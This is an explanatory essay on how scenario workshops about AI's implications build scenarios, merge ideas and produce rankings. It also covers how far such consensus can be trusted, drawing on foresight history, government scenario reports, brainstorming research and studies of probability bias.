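# Scenario workshops and participant rankings of AI's implications: how group consensus is formed and how far to trust it

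## What a scenario workshop is and what its rankings claim

A scenario workshop is a meeting at which invited people imagine several possible futures for a subject, work out what would follow from each, and vote on which of those consequences matter most. Companies and governments have used scenarios for more than fifty years, on subjects from nuclear war to urban housing, and many organisations now run scenario workshops on artificial intelligence. The organisers usually publish a report afterwards, and the ranked list of consequences is the easiest part of it to quote.

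A *scenario* is a coherent story of one possible future that people use to think with, not to predict. A *forecast* gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a given date. "There is a 30% chance that a driverless taxi service operates in Paris by the end of 2030" is a forecast. Anyone can check the outcome in January 2031, and after enough such forecasts, people can judge how good the forecaster is. A story in which Paris has turned its parking spaces into gardens because hardly anyone owns a car is a scenario. Scoring it makes little sense, since its author never gave a probability and only some of the details might come true.

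A *driving force* is a factor, such as regulation or the cost of computing, that influences how the future turns out. Practitioners call a driving force a *critical uncertainty* if they judge it important and hard to predict, and they use these uncertainties to distinguish scenarios. An *implication* is a consequence that participants say would follow from a scenario or a development, such as the city losing its income from parking in the Paris story. The *facilitator* is the person who runs the session, groups the ideas and conducts the vote.

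### Two days, step by step

Scenario workshops have no standard format. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the UK Government Office for Science's manual for officials, offers twelve tools and several ways of combining them. But a workshop that ends in a ranking typically goes through the stages below, illustrated with an imaginary workshop on how AI will change the courts by 2040.

The organisers settle the question and invite participants weeks beforehand. The Government Office for Science suggests 10 to 20 people for an exercise that builds new scenarios and tests policies against them. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) used 21 experts. The usual advice is to mix policy, academic and industry experts and to think about who else the work will affect. A workshop on the courts might include six lawyers, five AI researchers, four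 civil servants, three judges and two people from charities. With five police officers in place of the researchers, the same procedure would probably give a different ranking.

Participants may get some reading in advance, such as an analysis of current trends. On the first morning the facilitator tries to loosen them up, for instance by asking them to describe their own lives in thirty years. Facilitators also ask people to set probability aside. The Government Office for Science advises, "Do not limit yourself to what seems likely or acceptable." This is sensible when participants spend their working lives inside current policy, but it means that the group later votes on ideas people came up with after being asked to ignore how likely they were.

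Building the scenarios takes up the rest of the first day. Participants write driving forces on sticky notes and vote on them with coloured dots, which the Government Office for Science's worksheet for facilitators, *Driver Mapping* (2024), lists as equipment. A companion worksheet, *Scenarios*, starts from at least ten critical uncertainties. Groups of four to eight people restate each one as a line between two opposite outcomes. For the courts, one line might run from "judges rely on rulings drafted by AI" to "the law forbids it". Everyone votes on the lines, the facilitator crosses the two with the most votes, and each of the four quadrants becomes a scenario. The group's votes therefore determine which futures it considers when it later lists implications.

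Some organisers do more to choose the futures that participants consider. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* describes a 2026 workshop where participants worked with two futures. *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (Hermann, 2026) describes an AI workshop whose organisers told one group of five to imagine a dystopia, another a utopia and a third something in between.

On the second day, each group takes a scenario and lists what would follow from it. Many use a futures wheel, a diagram with a development in the middle, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and their consequences in an outer ring. Four groups can easily fill 80 sticky notes, many near-duplicates, so the facilitator merges and rewords them until perhaps 25 items remain. The facilitator might merge "Poor defendants get the worse AI" and "rich litigants win more often" into "unequal access".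 Participants then vote on the merged items, which may no longer match what anyone wrote.

The vote can be quick. In the simplest version, each participant places a fixed number of stickers on the items that seem most important. In others, participants score every item for how much it would matter (an importance rating) or how unexpected it is (a surprise rating), and the facilitator adds up or averages the scores. Some organisers instead use private ballots, as in the nominal group technique, or rounds of anonymous questionnaires, as in a Delphi study.

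The organisers write the report after the workshop, and often this is when the word "consensus" is introduced. They may infer consensus from a count of votes, from a lack of objections, or from a general impression of the discussion. Open Society Foundations' *AI in Journalism Futures* (2024) includes the phrase "rough consensus of the participants", but also states that the text is its authors' interpretation of what participants submitted and discussed. Both descriptions can be true, but readers would still want to know how many people agreed and what they agreed to.

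### Where the method came from

Scenarios began as a way of thinking about nuclear war. In the 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military, were using computers to compare weapons systems, sometimes thousands at a time. Herman Kahn, one of the analysts, thought these calculations missed the harder problem. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) recounts how Kahn and a colleague, Irwin Mann, separated "statistical uncertainty", the random variation that mathematics can handle, from "real uncertainty", which comes from differences in people's assumptions and objectives. They thought no probability calculation could capture real uncertainty.

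Kahn wrote scenarios to deal with uncertainty. Each was meant to show how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. He was open about having made the stories up. The writer Leo Rosten suggested the name "scenario", according to strategy+business. In 1961 Kahn left RAND and helped found the Hudson Institute, which later sold the technique to large companies.

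One of those companies was Shell, which did much to make scenarios famous. Pierre Wack, a planner at its French subsidiary, tried them out by combining two uncertainties into four scenarios: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil market. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, calls the result disappointing because combining obvious uncertainties produced only simplistic strategies that contradicted each other. He concluded that planners had to separate what was really uncertain from what earlier events had already settled. For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach the cities downstream within days. Shell began using scenarios experimentally in 1971 and recommended them throughout the group in 1973.

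In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, and an oil embargo followed. Shell (2013) says it was mentally ready because its planners had already made managers imagine an oil crisis. Fosbrook questions whether the scenarios improved Shell's strategy or finances. She cites three Shell insiders for the view that the story of scenarios letting the company anticipate the crises of 1973 and 1979 is an urban legend.

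Wack's account suggests something in between. Shell had concluded from long-range studies before 1971 that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers, which was correct and important. But in the first four scenarios the planners showed top management, the oil states raised their taxes at a renegotiation due in 1975, two years after the actual shock. The conclusion about buyers and sellers was also much closer to a forecast than to a scenario, since it rested on an analysis of supply, demand and reserves. The best evidence for Shell's foresight is therefore mostly evidence for the value of its market analysis, and only weak evidence for the value of its scenarios.

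*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archive, describes how the company also sent its first batch of scenarios to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. It treats the scenarios partly as tools of influence, meant to convince managers, governments and the public that big oil companies had a lasting role. Other sponsors of scenarios may also want to influence the people who read them.

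Meanwhile, others were developing workshops for ordinary citizens. In the 1970s Robert Jungk devised the future workshop with Rüdiger Lutz and Norbert Müllert. In it, people with little experience of planning criticise a present problem, imagine a better future and then check which of their ideas are workable. The Danish Board of Technology, which the government set up in 1986, used a very similar sequence but gave participants finished scenarios to criticise.

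*Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark* (Andersen and Jæger, 2001) describes the Board's 1992 project on ecological housing. Its four scenarios each described a family's day in 2010. In one, a man phones his kitchen on the way home to have a ready-made eco-meal moved from the freezer to the microwave. Residents, policymakers, business people and experts from four towns met in workshops of 20 to 25, grouped first by role and then by town. They criticised the scenarios, developed their own visions and drew up local action plans for energy, water and waste. A national plan followed in January 1993, and the environment ministry carried out part of it, but nobody monitored the long-term changes in the four towns.

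The Danish rules explicitly told participants not to pick a favourite scenario or judge which was most probable. Participants instead ranked proposals for action at the end. Nielsen and Hansen report in *Involving Citizens in Sustainable Development* that the method has since spread across Europe, with encouragement from the EU. None of these forerunners set out to rank consequences by likelihood.

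### Why AI attracts the method

Forecasters like to start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. An insurer can price fire cover because some houses burn down every year. Nobody has a comparable record of societies in which machines took over most office work. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) warns that past trends may be only a limited guide to emerging technologies, though he still thinks they are worth tracking. There are useful data for narrow questions, such as how much computing power the largest models will use next year.

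AI also changes so quickly that careful work can be out of date within a few years. The five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* date from 2023. The report opens with a list of unknowns: what the most advanced models will be able to do, who will own them, how safe they will be, how people will use them, and what the geopolitical context will be. By 2026, capabilities, investment and adoption had grown so much that the Office replaced the scenarios with a new set in *AI Scenarios 2030*.

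Another problem is that no single profession knows enough. Someone who trains language models may know little about the rules of evidence, and few judges could explain how a model learns. Avin finds that AI researchers, economists, risk analysts and philosophers have each written about AI's future from within their own discipline, and that their arguments are good but their predictions mostly poor. Bringing people from different professions together is an obvious remedy, but doing it well is expensive.

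These are decent reasons to hold a workshop. But the lack of earlier cases that makes forecasting hard also leaves very little to check a workshop's ranking against.

### Four claims that people rest on a ranking

Suppose the top item in the courts workshop is "judges can no longer trust audio and video evidence", and 14 of the 20 participants put a sticker on it. A reader might take this to show what these participants think, what experts in general think, what is likely to happen, or what deserves preparation. Each of these four claims needs its own evidence.

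The evidence for *what these people think* is the ballots, along with the exact wording of the items, the question that participants answered and the rule for counting. A sticker means that a participant considered an item among the most important on the list, which the facilitator had merged. Discussion shortly before the vote may also have changed participants' opinions. It may have been meant to, since the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) lists building consensus among stakeholders as one of the benefits of futures work.

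A claim about *what experts in general think* requires a definition of who counts as an expert and a sample that represents them. The organisers chose the 20 participants rather than sampling them at random, and Avin notes that when governments gather expert views in this way, the results depend heavily on who takes part. Even with a random sample of all the relevant experts, 14 votes out of 20 would put support at 70%, give or take about 20 percentage points. A large survey or several independent panels would give better evidence.

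Neither of those would establish *what is likely*. Avin argues that surveys are useful as a record of current beliefs but are not calibrated predictions, since all the estimates could be wrong in the same way. A claim about likelihood needs a checkable event, a date, a probability, and some reason to trust the people who supplied the number, ideally their record on similar questions. "Judges can no longer trust audio and video evidence" has no date, and it isn't clear what would count as it happening. A participant could also give it a sticker because it would be so serious if it happened, while thinking it has a 5% chance.

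A ranking can be read as a claim about what deserves preparation, which is closest to what practitioners usually want from scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five AI futures, partly to provoke thought, and recommends stress-testing policies against a range of futures. A policy that works tolerably in all of them is attractive even if nobody knows which will happen. But whether to prepare for one particular implication depends on what the preparation would require and how much it would help.

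Suppose a national laboratory for authenticating recordings would cost £20 million, a collapse of trust in recordings would cost the courts £1 billion, and the laboratory would prevent half of that loss. The laboratory is then worth building if the chance of a collapse is above 4% (20 divided by 500). A minister who knew these figures would not need to know whether the chance was 10% or 60%, so preparation can be justified on much rougher evidence about likelihood than a forecast requires. Conversely, a near-certain development may deserve no preparation if no affordable measure would reduce the harm. The 14 stickers give at best a vague idea of the £1 billion loss, and no information about what the laboratory would cost or how well it would work.

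## How scenarios are built and implications drawn from them

Participants can vote only for items on the list, and most of those items come from the scenarios they considered. A group that has spent a day imagining mass unemployment will write a lot of notes about jobs. The choice of scenarios, and later the merging of notes, can therefore determine much of the result before anyone votes.

### Choosing the uncertainties

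Groups usually start from a long list of driving forces and place each one on a grid. In the Government Office for Science's version, the vertical axis shows how important a force is to the policy area, and the horizontal axis shows how certain its outcome is. Forces high in importance and low in certainty become the critical uncertainties. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, ranks driving forces by the same two criteria.

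In the imaginary workshop on AI in the courts, the grid might contain these six forces, with made-up average scores out of 10:

| Driving force | Importance | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the law lets judges use AI to draft rulings | 9 | 8 |
| Whether courts can tell real recordings from fakes | 8 | 8 |
| How many people go to court without a lawyer | 7 | 6 |
| The price of legal advice from AI | 9 | 2 |
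| How many judges retire | 4 | 2 |
| Which company supplies the courts' software | 3 | 9 |

The facilitator crosses the first two, which gives four stories:

- Judges may use AI, and courts can spot fakes. Most cases finish within weeks.
- Judges may use AI, but courts can't spot fakes. AI drafts confident rulings from evidence that may be false.
- The law forbids AI drafting, and courts can spot fakes. Courts look much like today's, with longer queues.
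- The law forbids AI drafting, and courts can't spot fakes. Judges go back to relying on witnesses and paper.

The price of legal advice ties for the highest importance score, but the group feels sure that advice will be cheap, so it is cheap in all four stories. That is sensible if the group is right, but if advice turns out to be expensive, nobody will have listed the implications. The grid records how uncertain people feel, and people who read the same news can easily feel certain of the same mistaken prediction.

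People without lawyers don't get an axis because a two-by-two matrix has only two. The axes also need to be fairly independent. If a flood of fake recordings would lead parliament to ban AI from the courts, a scenario with both the flood and AI in court is hard to believe, and the group will be listing consequences of a future that couldn't come about.

FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a short guide from an arts and research network, warns that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present. This is to be expected, because people choose the axes from issues they are already arguing about.

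More lines give more variety, but each added line doubles the number of stories. Three lines give eight stories, five give 32 and nine give 512. No workshop can explore 32 futures, so someone has to discard most of them. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 59 computing papers that use scenarios, quotes an earlier scholar's view that scenarios are "always selective and political". Two recent AI projects selected their scenarios in quite different ways.

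### The UK government's five futures

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began in 2023 with a list of 27 uncertainties. The Office grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Each of the five had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The Office tested each outcome against every other and threw out combinations that looked implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help pick the five that were most diverse and interesting. More than 70 people from industry, academia and government contributed at some stage, in workshops or as reviewers.

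The experts weren't voting on how probable each scenario was. The Office deliberately left out any mostly benign future because it wanted to give policymakers problems to practise on. It also left out new UK policies, although it called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Both decisions are reasonable for stress-testing, but any implication people draw from these scenarios follows from a future that the Office picked for being difficult and in which the British government introduces no new policies.

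The final five scenarios cover a narrower range than the original 32 combinations. Half of those combinations had high global cooperation. The Government Office for Science rated each final scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, and none scored above 3 on global cooperation.

The Office also commissioned workshops in which members of the public discussed the scenarios. Participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, and they preferred *AI Disappoints*, the scenario in which progress is slow. One liked that "society is still here, and jobs are still here". It's hard to say how much of this reflects the public's attitude to AI, because the Office had already removed the pleasant futures.

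The work was quick because the Office wanted it ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The report is dated January 2024 and was made public in April 2025.

### What the 2026 revision changed

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set, again with five scenarios. Four of them descend from the old ones.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
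| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption score cut from 2 to 1; more on new uses for existing systems |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability score cut from 3 to 1; more on the opportunities of open models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption score raised from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, merged with Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety score cut from 4 to 1; cooperation score cut from 2 to 1 |
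| None | Augmented Growth | New: an economic boom in which most people keep their jobs |

The Office kept the uncertainties broadly as they were, rewrote all the evidence, and made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty. In 2023 the effect on jobs had been part of "level and distribution of use", but peer reviewers' comments led the Office to separate how widely people use AI from its effect on jobs. The separation matters because the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios both have AI that matches most humans at most cognitive tasks, and differ mainly in whether workers lose out.

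Mostly, though, the Government Office for Science updated the capability scale because AI had improved. It cites measurements by METR, a group that tests AI models, of the longest software tasks that leading models complete about half the time, which rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In the 2023 set, the low end of the scale was AI limited to "call and response" under human oversight. The new low end is AI that automates many digital tasks but struggles with longer, open-ended ones. A capability score of 1 therefore describes much stronger AI in 2026 than it did in 2023, and Open Frontier's fall from 3 to 1 is partly a change of scale. The improvement in AI also means that the scenario AI Disappoints was largely out of date about a year after publication.

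The Office added a favourable scenario, Augmented Growth, to the 2026 set to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, not because it had found that good outcomes were now more likely. A workshop that starts from the 2026 set will probably list more benefits than one that started from the 2023 set. Someone comparing the two lists could easily conclude that experts had become more optimistic about AI, when only the scenarios they were given had changed.

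The scores are fairly unreliable. In the annex on changes, Slow Burn's score for access rises from 1 to 2, but in the scenario itself the score is 3.

### Leaving the selection to staff

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, relied more on its own staff. Between August 2024 and April 2025 they drew up 25 parameters that could affect major decisions about AI, then cut them to nine that were reasonably independent of each other. They treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions have signed a binding safety agreement. The nine questions give the 512 combinations mentioned above.

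Staff then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The Centre spells out four rules for ruling these out, which together cut the 512 combinations to 210. Staff narrowed these to about ten narratives by discussing which futures resembled each other and which mattered most to policymakers. Twenty outside experts commented on drafts only after that. The Centre invited them from academia, civil society and government, and excluded people with direct ties to industry.

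The published rules are useful because readers can check them, and some do more than remove contradictions. One excludes futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The Centre for Future Generations says this is "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. Another assumes that, without an international agreement, one developer can't be a year ahead of all its competitors while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. A Chinese developer with a year's lead would seem to meet both conditions, so the rule removes that future too, probably unintentionally.

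Staff had assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in acute conflict, but after the experts commented, they added a second ending with a long, tense standoff. The Centre also considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it.

The Centre saw job loss as largely a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes, so it dropped job loss from its core parameters, while the British revision promoted it to a critical uncertainty. Both choices are defensible, though the Centre's makes it harder to distinguish two futures with equally capable AI and very different unemployment. The same 20 people would probably write more notes about work if they started from the British set, and more about arms races and treaties if they started from the Centre's.

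It isn't obvious which method is better. The British one drew on more people, but it's hard to tell why 13 combinations were kept and 19 were dropped. The Centre relied on fewer people's judgment but gave reasons that outsiders can dispute, and its yes-or-no questions are precise enough that they could be turned into forecasts.

### The futures wheel

Once a group has a scenario, it can work out what would follow with a futures wheel, a method Jerome Glenn invented in 1971. Participants put a development in the middle and ask what would happen next if it occurred. Their answers are the first-order consequences, which form the first ring. Asking the same question about each answer gives a second ring of second-order consequences, and another round gives the third. Three rounds are usually enough.

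For the courts, the middle of the wheel might read "judges may use AI to draft rulings". A first-order consequence is that cases finish faster. A second-order consequence is that more people sue, because going to court is now quick. The third-order consequence is that the backlog returns and the courts are as slow as before. The wheel is good for finding consequences like this last one, which few people would have reached in one step from "AI speeds up the courts".

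But every step is another chance to be wrong. If each of the three links has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that the chain brings the backlog back is about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), even assuming that judges get to use AI. Most of the wheel's notes are also at its outer edge. Five first-order consequences, with three further consequences each and two more for each of those, make 5 + 15 + 30 = 50 notes, of which 30 are third-order. When the facilitator copies "the backlog returns" onto a ballot, voters no longer see the three conditions it depends on. Working through such a chain may also make its end seem more likely than it did before.

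In some versions, participants filter the notes early. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) uses a version in which participants add a first-order consequence only if everyone agrees that it's plausible. This keeps out nonsense, but it also lets any participant block an idea that only one specialist can appreciate.

People find the outer rings, which hold the indirect effects, difficult to fill in. Aspen Digital's *Second and Third Order Effects of A.I* describes a two-and-a-half-day gathering in Hawaii in August 2024, with participants from technology, academia, philanthropy and the arts. As a warm-up, they named transformative technologies of the past 75 years, such as home air conditioning, the washing machine and GPS, and traced their indirect effects successfully. When they turned to AI, they kept returning to its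 first-order effects on the economy, democracy and the media. Aspen Digital attributes this partly to fatigue and to harms that participants already felt closely, and says they were still processing the present.

A simpler explanation is that the warm-up was a different task. Everyone knows what happened after the washing machine, so people only have to pick out the chain of events that actually happened. With AI they have to guess which of many possible chains will happen, and doing well at the first task is weak evidence of ability at the second.

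The group produced some chains in which one implication led to another. In one, AI takes over tasks that junior staff used to do, so juniors get less training and the profession eventually runs out of experts. Participants called this the "Last Masters" problem. In another, personalised AI teaching leads to more homeschooling, and then to fewer experiences that a whole society shares.

### What merging does to the list

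Aspen Digital arranged the discussion under five themes and put the "Last Masters" problem under "Labor and Augmentation". That is fine for a report that people read from start to finish, and the gathering wasn't trying to produce a ranking. If participants had voted on the themes, though, the count couldn't have shown whether a vote for labour came from someone worried about the supply of experts, someone worried about unemployment, or someone who hopes that AI will take over dangerous work.

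Facilitators have to merge some notes, partly because near-duplicates can split the vote, but there are usually several sensible ways to do it. The courts workshop produced three related notes: "law firms stop hiring graduates", "trainees never learn to draft" and "by 2050 nobody can check the AI's rulings". A facilitator could group all three under "legal jobs change", or combine the last two as "loss of legal expertise" and put the first with other notes about employment. Under the first grouping, participants can't vote for the third note, even though it may be the most important of the three.

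For the British scenarios, the Government Office for Science grouped 27 uncertainties into five. One of these, "level and distribution of use", combined seven uncertainties, including business adoption, professional skills, public sentiment and misuse. The resulting scale ran from light use and a public that doesn't like AI to heavy use and a public that does, so it couldn't represent a country that uses AI heavily but resents it. The Office restored some of what was lost when it wrote the narratives, and AI Disrupts the Workforce includes a strong public backlash. Participants in a vote can't make that correction, because they can only choose among the merged items.

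An easy partial remedy is for organisers to publish the original notes beside the merged items, so that readers can see what each item contains. They can also ask two people to merge the notes separately and compare the results. If the two lists differ a lot, the ranking depends on who merged the notes.

### Why people list more ideas alone

Many workshops have people call out ideas together, on the theory that one person's idea sparks another's. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s by comparing a group that talks with a "nominal group", the same number of people working alone. The experimenter pools the lists of those working alone and removes duplicates. The pooled list is nearly always longer than the talking group's list.

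Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, ran four experiments to find out why. They first tested whether people try less hard when nobody can tell who contributed what, and whether they hold ideas back for fear of being judged. Neither explained most of the gap. They then put group members in separate rooms, with lights that showed when someone else was speaking, and told some of them to speak only when the others were silent. Those people produced roughly half as many ideas as people who could speak whenever they liked, even when they couldn't hear each other. The main cause of the gap was waiting for a turn, which psychologists call production blocking.

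Brian Mullen, Craig Johnson and Eduardo Salas confirmed the loss in a 1991 meta-analysis of 20 studies and found that it grows with group size. Govers and colleagues cite production blocking as a reason to limit their workshops to seven people.

These experiments mostly used students and short, everyday questions. A judge and an AI researcher have less knowledge in common than two students do, so they may gain more from hearing each other. But it is easy to have everyone write notes in silence for ten minutes before anyone speaks. Nobody has to wait for a turn while writing, and the group can still talk afterwards.

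Generating more ideas doesn't guarantee a better choice. In *Productivity Is Not Enough*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) had people generate ideas and then select the best, either in talking groups of three or in nominal groups. The nominal groups produced more ideas, and more original ones. But both kinds of group selected ideas of about the same quality, no better than the average idea generated. This is the more worrying result for a workshop that ends in a ranking, because having participants write silently doesn't help them select better ideas.

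### Lists written by language models

Organisers can now get a long list of implications without participants. Commercial foresight platforms already combine the futures wheel with AI-suggested risks, but Govers and colleagues say that nobody had tested whether this improves the result. Two 2026 studies, both co-authored by Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs, looked at what language models contribute.

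Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, used a language model for every step of the futures wheel. They chose four products: a companion chatbot, a toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. Six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, each given a one-word attitude such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic", went through three rounds without seeing each other's answers, so they were in effect a nominal group. The researchers repeated the exercise 30 times per product. An average run produced 86 consequences for the toy and 110 for the griefbot. The researchers then used language models to set aside the benefits and remove duplicates, which left 27 and 47 distinct risks.

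For comparison, 84 people filled in futures wheels, each working alone, and 48 of them had no help from AI. The unaided experts' lists contained 7 to 17 distinct risks per product, and the unaided laypeople's lists contained 14 to 20. Separate panels of experts, 170 for the model's risks and 120 for the people's, then rated the risks without knowing where they came from. They rated the people's risks as more likely and more severe, and the model's as more novel. They judged 93% of the model's risks to be systemic, meaning they could affect society at large, compared with 12% to 43% for most of the unaided human lists.

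The 93% is less impressive than it looks, because the third-round instructions told the model to describe systemic consequences and defined the term. The model produced items like "Trust in mental health systems collapses nationally". Raters will tend to call that systemic because it describes something happening to a whole nation, whether or not a companion chatbot could cause it. Seven senior specialists who examined the lists more closely accepted only about 75% of the items as systemic. One doubted that griefbots could cause social cohesion to collapse.

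The specialists also added 19 risks of their own. One specialist asked what happens if a child tells the toy that someone is hurting them, and whether the school or the police would find out. Another worried about griefbots taking over funeral arrangements from families and religious communities. These are more concrete than most of what the model wrote, and a policymaker could act on them.

Fröhling and colleagues also found that the balance of risks and benefits in the list depended on the set-up. In a pilot without the assigned attitudes, over 90% of the model's third-round consequences were risks. An organiser who uses such a tool therefore influences how negative the list will be, perhaps without noticing. The number of consequences listed is probably well below what a model can produce. The researchers picked GPT-4.1 mini partly because GPT-5, which produced about 50% more consequences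 in their tests, cost about 75 times as much per run.

Govers and colleagues studied something closer to a real workshop. They ran ten sessions with 54 participants, who listed the benefits and risks of an AI product along with ways to reduce the risks. Six teams considered a companion chatbot and four considered a system for allocating kidneys to patients. Half the teams had an AI assistant that could offer hints, refine ideas, group notes and find real incidents.

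For the chatbot, the teams with AI produced 242 items, 48% more than the 163 from the teams without it. Experts rated the AI teams' risks as somewhat more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe, but no more novel. For the kidney system, the teams with AI produced 138 items against 98, and the ratings hardly differed. (The paper reports this second increase as 22%, but its own counts give 41%.) Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI, so its suggestions can't account for the whole difference in numbers. The assistant may have prompted people to think of more ideas themselves. It's also possible that the AI teams were simply better, since each combination of product, method and AI use had only one team. A comparison of five teams with five is weak evidence, even though the experts rated many notes.

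The two studies disagree about whether people or models identify broader risks. Fröhling and colleagues found that the model listed more systemic risks than people did. Govers and colleagues observed that people listed more systemic and longer-term risks, while the AI concentrated on what the model itself might do wrong. Differences in the instructions probably explain most of this disagreement. One team asked its model for consequences to society at large. The other told participants to think like developers and steered its assistant with a standard list of AI risks. Models and people also differ in other ways, but readers need to see the prompt before interpreting the implications a model lists.

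Participants liked the assistant best for grouping notes, the step where a facilitator has the most discretion. They were warier of its ideas, and several wanted to finish their own list before looking at the assistant's. That order makes sense because it keeps a record of what people thought of unaided. But teams often turned to the assistant when they were stuck or running out of time, and one participant said that under time pressure they became "less critical of what the tool said". If a workshop ends in a vote, participants may not have had time to question the last items added to the list.

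## How working through a story changes judgments of likelihood

By the time participants vote, they have spent most of a day adding to one scenario and tracing its consequences. The detail they add makes the story more convincing, even though a more detailed story is less likely to come true.

In the courts workshop, one group's story might have five steps: the law lets judges use AI to draft rulings, most judges do so, cases finish in weeks, many more people sue, and the government refuses to pay for extra judges. Steps in a story usually depend on each other, so the chance of each step should be judged given that the earlier ones have happened. If that chance is 80% for every step, the chances multiply, as they do along a futures wheel, to about 33% for the whole story, which means it probably won't happen even though each step is likely to follow the ones before it.

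Few people do this multiplication when they hear a story. They notice how well the parts fit together, and extra parts can improve the fit. For example, "Many more people sue" sounds arbitrary on its own but natural to someone who has just heard that cases finish in weeks.

The 33% is only the chance of this particular sequence of events. Courts might be overwhelmed in 2040 for some other reason, so a story can be improbable even when its ending is likely.

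### The conjunction fallacy

Two events together can't be more probable than either one, because whenever both happen, each one happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called judging otherwise the conjunction fallacy and tested for it in many experiments. In the most famous, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Practising physicians did no better when judging patients' symptoms. On average, 91% of them ranked an unlikely symptom plus a typical one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone.

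Linda's story misleads people because feminism fits her personality. Scenarios rely more on cause and effect, which Tversky and Kahneman tested separately. They asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with a different, unrelated man being over 55, the share fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks apparently accounted for about half of the errors.

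The experiment closest to a scenario workshop took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the other group for the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The forecasters also gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, but a 0.36% chance to both a dramatic rise in oil prices and the same fall in consumption.

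One objection is that no individual forecaster was inconsistent, since each saw only one version. The story about Poland reminded the second group how relations might break down, and they could sensibly have raised their estimate of a breakdown. If so, the first group had failed to imagine that possibility, and the second made no logical error. That may well be part of the explanation, but it can't account for the Linda problem or the physicians' answers, because those participants saw both options side by side. A workshop still has a problem if some items on the ballot come with a story and others don't. "A forged recording convicts an innocent man, and judges stop trusting recordings" might get more votes for likelihood than "judges stop trusting recordings", even though the second is true whenever the first is.

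Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses committed the fallacy when they rated the two statements about Linda. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) points out that Tversky and Kahneman designed the Linda problem to produce the error, which doesn't occur for most pairs of events. The error is more common when one event is much more probable than the other, and when one is very likely given the other. A good scenario meets the second condition, because its writers look for events that lead to one another.

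### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Participants picture themselves in the scenarios they read. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) studied 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election. Those he asked to imagine Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those he asked to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's season record didn't differ. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it made no difference in either experiment. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely once it is easier to imagine, even if nobody has worked out why it would happen.

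Later experiments found similar effects when people imagined committing a crime, winning a prize, catching a disease or giving blood. In *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013), 30 students imagined pleasant, unpleasant and neutral meetings in familiar places with people they knew. On the final day, they returned to each meeting either once or four times and rated its plausibility from 1 to 5.

| Imagined meeting | Rating after one repetition | Rating after four |
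|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The change for neutral meetings was small enough to be due to chance. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in ease, detail and emotional arousal, but this correlation doesn't show which of these caused plausibility ratings to rise.

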